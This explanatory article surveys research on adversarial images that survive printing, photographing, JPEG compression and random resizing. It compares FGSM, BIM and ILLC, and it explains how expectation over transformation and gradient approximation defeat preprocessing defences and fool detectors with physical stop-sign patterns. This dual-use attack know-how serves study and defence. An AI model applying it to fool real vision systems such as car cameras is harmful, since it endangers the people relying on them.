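The interaction between two pixel changes is their combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects, averaged over different selections of the other pixels. If two changes add 1 each on their own but 5 together, their interaction is 3. A camera that wipes out one of them cuts the effect from 5 to 1, whereas losing one of two independent changes that add 2.5 each would cut it only to 2.5.

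They proved that an attack with many steps generally produces larger interactions than a single step of roughly the same size. The proof covers steps along the raw gradient, not its sign. In their experiments on ResNet and DenseNet networks, changes of the same Euclidean length transferred less well when their interactions were larger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, add that interactions that depend on many other pixels at once transfer worst. Both papers study transfer between networks, so they make co-adaptation a plausible cause of the photo results but don't test it on photos.

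The noise results support the same conclusion. Noise destroyed more adversarial images than changes in brightness or contrast did. If a network's scores were linear, random noise would mostly cancel out and rarely restore the right answer, so many of those images must depend on fairly exact pixel values. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used the same measure, destruction rate, to test attacks that average the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. At ε = 15, the resulting images survived both noise and other transformations better. Averaging should favour patterns that don't depend on exact values, but it may also steady the direction of the steps and so make the total change larger. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to print FGSM, BIM and ILLC versions of the same pictures with changes of equal Euclidean size.

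## Does the ranking hold for other transformations?

FGSM images survive JPEG compression better than BIM images do, and in the 2016 experiments they also survived printing and photographing better. But when Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed printed stop signs from half a metre away, the BIM images survived better. The order also depends on whether the attacker allows for the transformation, because an iterative attack that averages its gradient over many transformed copies of an image can survive transformations that undo ordinary iterative attacks. These comparisons date from 2016 to 2018 and used convolutional networks, so they don't show how the methods rank on vision-language models. Only the 2016 experiments included ILLC, which ranked last.

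### Stop signs at two distances

In the 2016 experiment, the phone stayed roughly in front of the page. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car's camera records a sign from changing distances and angles, which changes the pixels in the image. They tested this on YOLO, an object detector, which finds and labels several objects in a scene rather than giving the whole picture one label as a classifier does.

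Lu and colleagues took 180 photos of stop signs from a car and cropped the signs out of the first 100. For each sign they computed an FGSM, a BIM and an L-BFGS version, pushing all of YOLO's outputs towards zero so that it would report no objects. To show that even strong attacks fail, they set the budget at 51, more than three times the largest in the 2016 photo test. BIM took 20 steps of 10. They printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres.

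They also attacked a traffic-sign classifier, using the last 30 photos. The table gives the share of signs detected in the new photos and the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that the camera undid:

| Attacked network | Images | Detected, 0.5 m | Destruction rate, 0.5 m | Detected, 1.5 m | Destruction rate, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Clean | 65% | – | 28% | – |
| YOLO | FGSM | 57% | 78% | 29% | 82% |
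| YOLO | BIM | 29% | 32% | 27% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 51% | 33% | 93% |
| Classifier | Clean | 67% | – | 30% | – |
| Classifier | FGSM | 47% | 70% | 7% | 22% |
| Classifier | BIM | 40% | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 90% | 34% | 100% |

The destruction rates are consistent with counting only signs that were detected in the clean photo from the same distance. If so, YOLO recovered 51 of 65 FGSM signs at half a metre but only 21 of 65 BIM signs. That gap is too large to be chance, and it reverses the 2016 order. The settings may explain the reversal, though nobody has tested this. FGSM relies on a linear approximation that is poor at a budget of 51. BIM's steps could add up to 200, so many of its pixel values probably ended at the limit, which would make its total change nearly as large as FGSM's.

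At 1.5 metres, the attacks on YOLO had no measurable effect. YOLO missed 5 FGSM signs that it had found in the clean photos, but found 6 that it had missed in the clean photos. For BIM, the counts were 4 and 3. YOLO is poor at detecting small objects, and it found fewer than half as many clean signs at this distance as at half a metre.

The FGSM images computed on the classifier worked better from farther away, where their destruction rate fell from 70 per cent to 22. Lu and colleagues explain that these perturbations were coarser than the ones computed on YOLO, so a distant camera could still record them. The 22 per cent comes from only nine signs, though. According to the caption of their results, YOLO also scored the images computed on the classifier, so those rows may measure transfer between networks as well as whether the perturbations survive being photographed.

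There is much less evidence on angle. In the laboratory, YOLO labelled one FGSM sign a toilet from a single angle at about 20 centimetres but recognised it from every other angle. In a road test, Lu and colleagues fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one adversarial sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over successive frames. They left open whether an attacker could make a pattern that works from most distances and angles.

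### JPEG compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, usually with larger steps for finer patterns. If the step is 20, every strength between −10 and 10 becomes zero, so an adversarial change that stays within that range disappears.

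The first detailed test covered only FGSM. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked OverFeat, a convolutional network that classified 58 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Compressing the adversarial images at JPEG quality 75, on a scale of 1 to 100, raised accuracy from 23 to 48 per cent at ε = 1, from 11 to 26 per cent at ε = 5, and from 9 to 17 per cent at ε = 10.

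Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same strength would help. They took the changes that JPEG had made to the ε = 1 images, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them back to the adversarial images. Accuracy fell to 7 per cent, so JPEG helps because of the particular detail it removes.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *Shield*, compared FGSM with BIM on all 50,000 validation images at ε = 4. The attacker had the weights of the network, a ResNet-50, but didn't know about the compression. These are the top-1 accuracies:

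| Processing | Clean | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 73.0% | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 71.5% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 71.1% | 60.1% | 51.1% |

BIM reduces accuracy more than FGSM before JPEG compression but less after it, at every quality setting. Even quality 100, the lightest setting, recovers 66 per cent of the accuracy lost to BIM, compared with 45 per cent for FGSM. JPEG stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which may explain why light compression has such a large effect. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, gives the same ranking.

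The size of the changes explains less here than it might in the 2016 photo test, because FGSM's average change was only 12 per cent larger than BIM's by Euclidean length. The formula that Das and colleagues print for BIM uses ε as the size of every step, like the one in Yuan and colleagues' survey. If their software did the same, that could explain why the difference was unusually small, and the result may not apply exactly to BIM with small steps.

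Das and colleagues also combined compression with transfer by compressing the images at quality 100 and then classifying them with Inception v4. The model's accuracy was 79.1 per cent on clean images, 74.8 per cent on BIM images and 71.0 per cent on FGSM images.

Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, used larger budgets, on Inception v3 and 1,000 images. They set the strength of compression by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how close the compressed image is to the uncompressed one:

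PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS error)

A lower PSNR means stronger compression. At 31 decibels (dB) the RMS error is about 7 on the 0 to 255 scale, and at 23 dB it is about 18. The table gives top-1 accuracy after JPEG compression:

| Compression | FGSM, ε = 10 | BIM, ε = 15 | FGSM, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 1.6% | 26.6% |
| 31 dB | 26.0% | 3.1% | 28.3% |
| 28 dB | 31.9% | 22.9% | 28.3% |
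| 25 dB | 45.7% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| 23 dB | 41.5% | 39.3% | 36.1% |

Light compression barely improved accuracy on either method's images, so BIM remained far more harmful. At 25 dB, accuracy rose by 44 points on BIM images but by only 21 and 5 points on the two sets of FGSM images. Even so, BIM still reduced accuracy about as much as FGSM at ε = 10.

Setting the strength by PSNR partly protects larger adversarial changes. FGSM at ε = 20 has an RMS change close to 20, so a compressed image that may differ from the adversarial one by an RMS of only 18 must keep part of that change. Aydemir and colleagues suspected a similar problem, because compression to a fixed PSNR tends to preserve the adversarial noise along with the picture.

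They also compressed the images to the smallest files their software could produce. With JPEG2000, a newer format that doesn't divide the picture into blocks, accuracy was 51.1 per cent for BIM, 52.3 per cent for FGSM at ε = 10 and 42.8 per cent for FGSM at ε = 20. Accuracy again rose most for BIM images, by 50 points, compared with 28 and 16 for the two FGSM settings, so the limit on PSNR was not the only reason for the difference.

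### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each picture from 299 pixels wide to a random width between 299 and 330. They placed it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels wide, which gave 12,528 possible patterns. Their test used 5,000 photographs that every network classified correctly, and Inception v3 still recognised 97.3 per cent of the clean versions after this processing.

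They compared FGSM with two iterative attacks, but neither was BIM. One was Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The other was DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundary between classes as flat and takes the shortest step across it. These are Inception v3's accuracies:

| Attack | No processing | Random processing, attacker unaware | Random processing, attacker uses 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
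| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

When the attacker didn't know about the processing, the processing undid at least 97 per cent of the iterative attacks' successes, but only about 29 per cent of FGSM's at ε = 10. The FGSM figure assumes that the photographs on which the attack had failed stayed correct. In a separate test on 500 photographs, enlarging the pictures by just one pixel, from 330 to 331, restored accuracy to 97.8 per cent on Carlini and Wagner's images, but only to 51.0 per cent on FGSM images at ε = 10.

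Xie and colleagues attributed the difference to iterative attacks overfitting the network. But DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack both look for the smallest change that fools the network. When Das and colleagues ran these two attacks on ResNet-50, the changes to the images were 24 to 30 times smaller by Euclidean length than FGSM's at ε = 4. Size alone could therefore explain much of the difference, and the test gives little information about BIM.

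The last column of the table gives results for an attacker who knows about the processing and computes each image to work on 21 fixed patterns at once, which Xie and colleagues tested on 500 photographs. FGSM at ε = 10 became as effective as it was without any processing, and accuracy on Carlini and Wagner's images fell by 34 points. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible.

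### Averaging the gradient over transformations

An attacker doesn't need to try every pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which draws a few random transformations at each step and averages their gradients. The idea is easiest to see when added to BIM:

BIM: X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_true)) }

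BIM with EOT: X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · sign( (1/n) Σ_i ∇_X J(t_i(X_N), y_true) ) }

Here t_1 to t_n are transformations, such as random rotations or changes in brightness, sampled again at each step. The gradient passes back through each transformation to the original pixels.

Suppose raising one pixel value increases the loss at a rate of 4 on the untouched picture, but at −3 on each of two rotated copies. BIM uses only the first rate, so it raises the value. EOT averages all three rates, gets about −0.7, and lowers it. Both methods would raise a second pixel value whose rate is 1 on all three images. Averaging therefore favours changes that increase the loss across many views over changes that increase it strongly on one.

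Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used a targeted version and replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on visible change:

maximise over X′: E_{t∼T}[ log p(y_target|t(X′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(X′)) − LAB(t(X))‖₂ ]

T is the chosen distribution of transformations, and E is the average over it. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They maximised this expression with projected gradient descent, clipping pixel values to their valid range.

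Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT against the random resizing defence. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had left Inception v3 with 32.8 per cent accuracy, which matches their result for FGSM at ε = 10. The iterative attack with EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0 per cent with a smaller perturbation budget of about 8. It also reached its chosen target class on every image, even though an attack counted as a success only if the network was wrong in all ten random trials.

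JPEG compression presents a different problem, because rounding gives the attacker no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner compressed the image as usual to compute the network's output, but treated compression as if it changed nothing when they computed the gradient:

∇_X J(JPEG(X), y) ≈ ∇_Z J(Z, y), evaluated at Z = JPEG(X)

The approximation works because the compressed picture closely resembles the original, and small errors in the gradient matter less over many steps. Among the transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested as defences, the approximation alone defeated JPEG compression, and EOT alone defeated random cropping and rescaling. Image quilting and rebuilding a smooth image from a random selection of pixels took both methods to defeat. An RMS change of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale reduced accuracy under the strongest of these defences to zero.

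These results show that iteration does not in itself make adversarial images fragile. BIM adapts its changes to the exact digital picture because it computes gradients only on that picture. If the attacker computes gradients on compressed or resized copies, the extra steps adapt the image to the processing instead. FGSM has the advantage only when the attacker ignores the transformation.

### Simulated views and printed objects

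For flat pictures, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and gave each a random target class. To imitate printing and photographing, they scaled the pictures by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated them by up to 22.5 degrees either way, moved them, changed their brightness and added noise. They tested these pictures only in simulation. For three-dimensional objects, they altered the surface colours and computed gradients through the software that draws the object from different viewpoints. Each step used the average loss over 40 views.

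All the tests used Inception v3:

| Test | Views per item | Target class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured 3D objects, simulated | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photos | 82% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photos | 59% | 10% |

The network classified unaltered prints of the turtle and baseball correctly in every photo. To make the adversarial prints work, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues included errors in lighting and printed colour among the transformations. Many of the failures were close to the target. For example, when the network didn't label the adversarial turtle a rifle, it often chose a revolver or a holster.

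The target class survives much more often here than with ILLC, whose target survived in at most 28 per cent of successful images in the 2016 photo test. The comparison is rough because EOT's targets were random instead of least likely and its changes had no fixed L∞ limit. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change, and some of their changes were noticeable. They don't guarantee that the method works for views outside the chosen range.

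### The reply to the stop-sign test

The printed turtle made with EOT fools the network from many sides, which resolves most of Lu and colleagues' question about angle. The EOT results are less informative about distance, because the simulated camera for the 3D objects moved only between 2.5 and 3.0 units away, a ratio of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues' two distances differ by a factor of three. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) makes this point, describing such objects as misclassified from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance".

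Inception v3 is also a classifier, and a detector has to find an object before it can label it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), a follow-up to Lu and colleagues' paper, tested another group's adversarial signs. The signs fooled a classifier given a cropped and resized picture of the sign, but not the detectors YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The follow-up argues that a pattern would also have to survive small errors in where the detector draws its box around the sign, and that there was no evidence such patterns existed.

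Other researchers soon produced such patterns. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and from different perspectives. It started from an algorithm for attacking classifiers, whose changes were not enough to fool detectors. *ShapeShifter* (2018) reports a physical attack on Faster R-CNN that used large, undisguised changes to the sign. A person would probably notice them but still recognise a stop sign, so the attack lacks the near-invisibility that the small budgets of FGSM, BIM and ILLC were meant to preserve.
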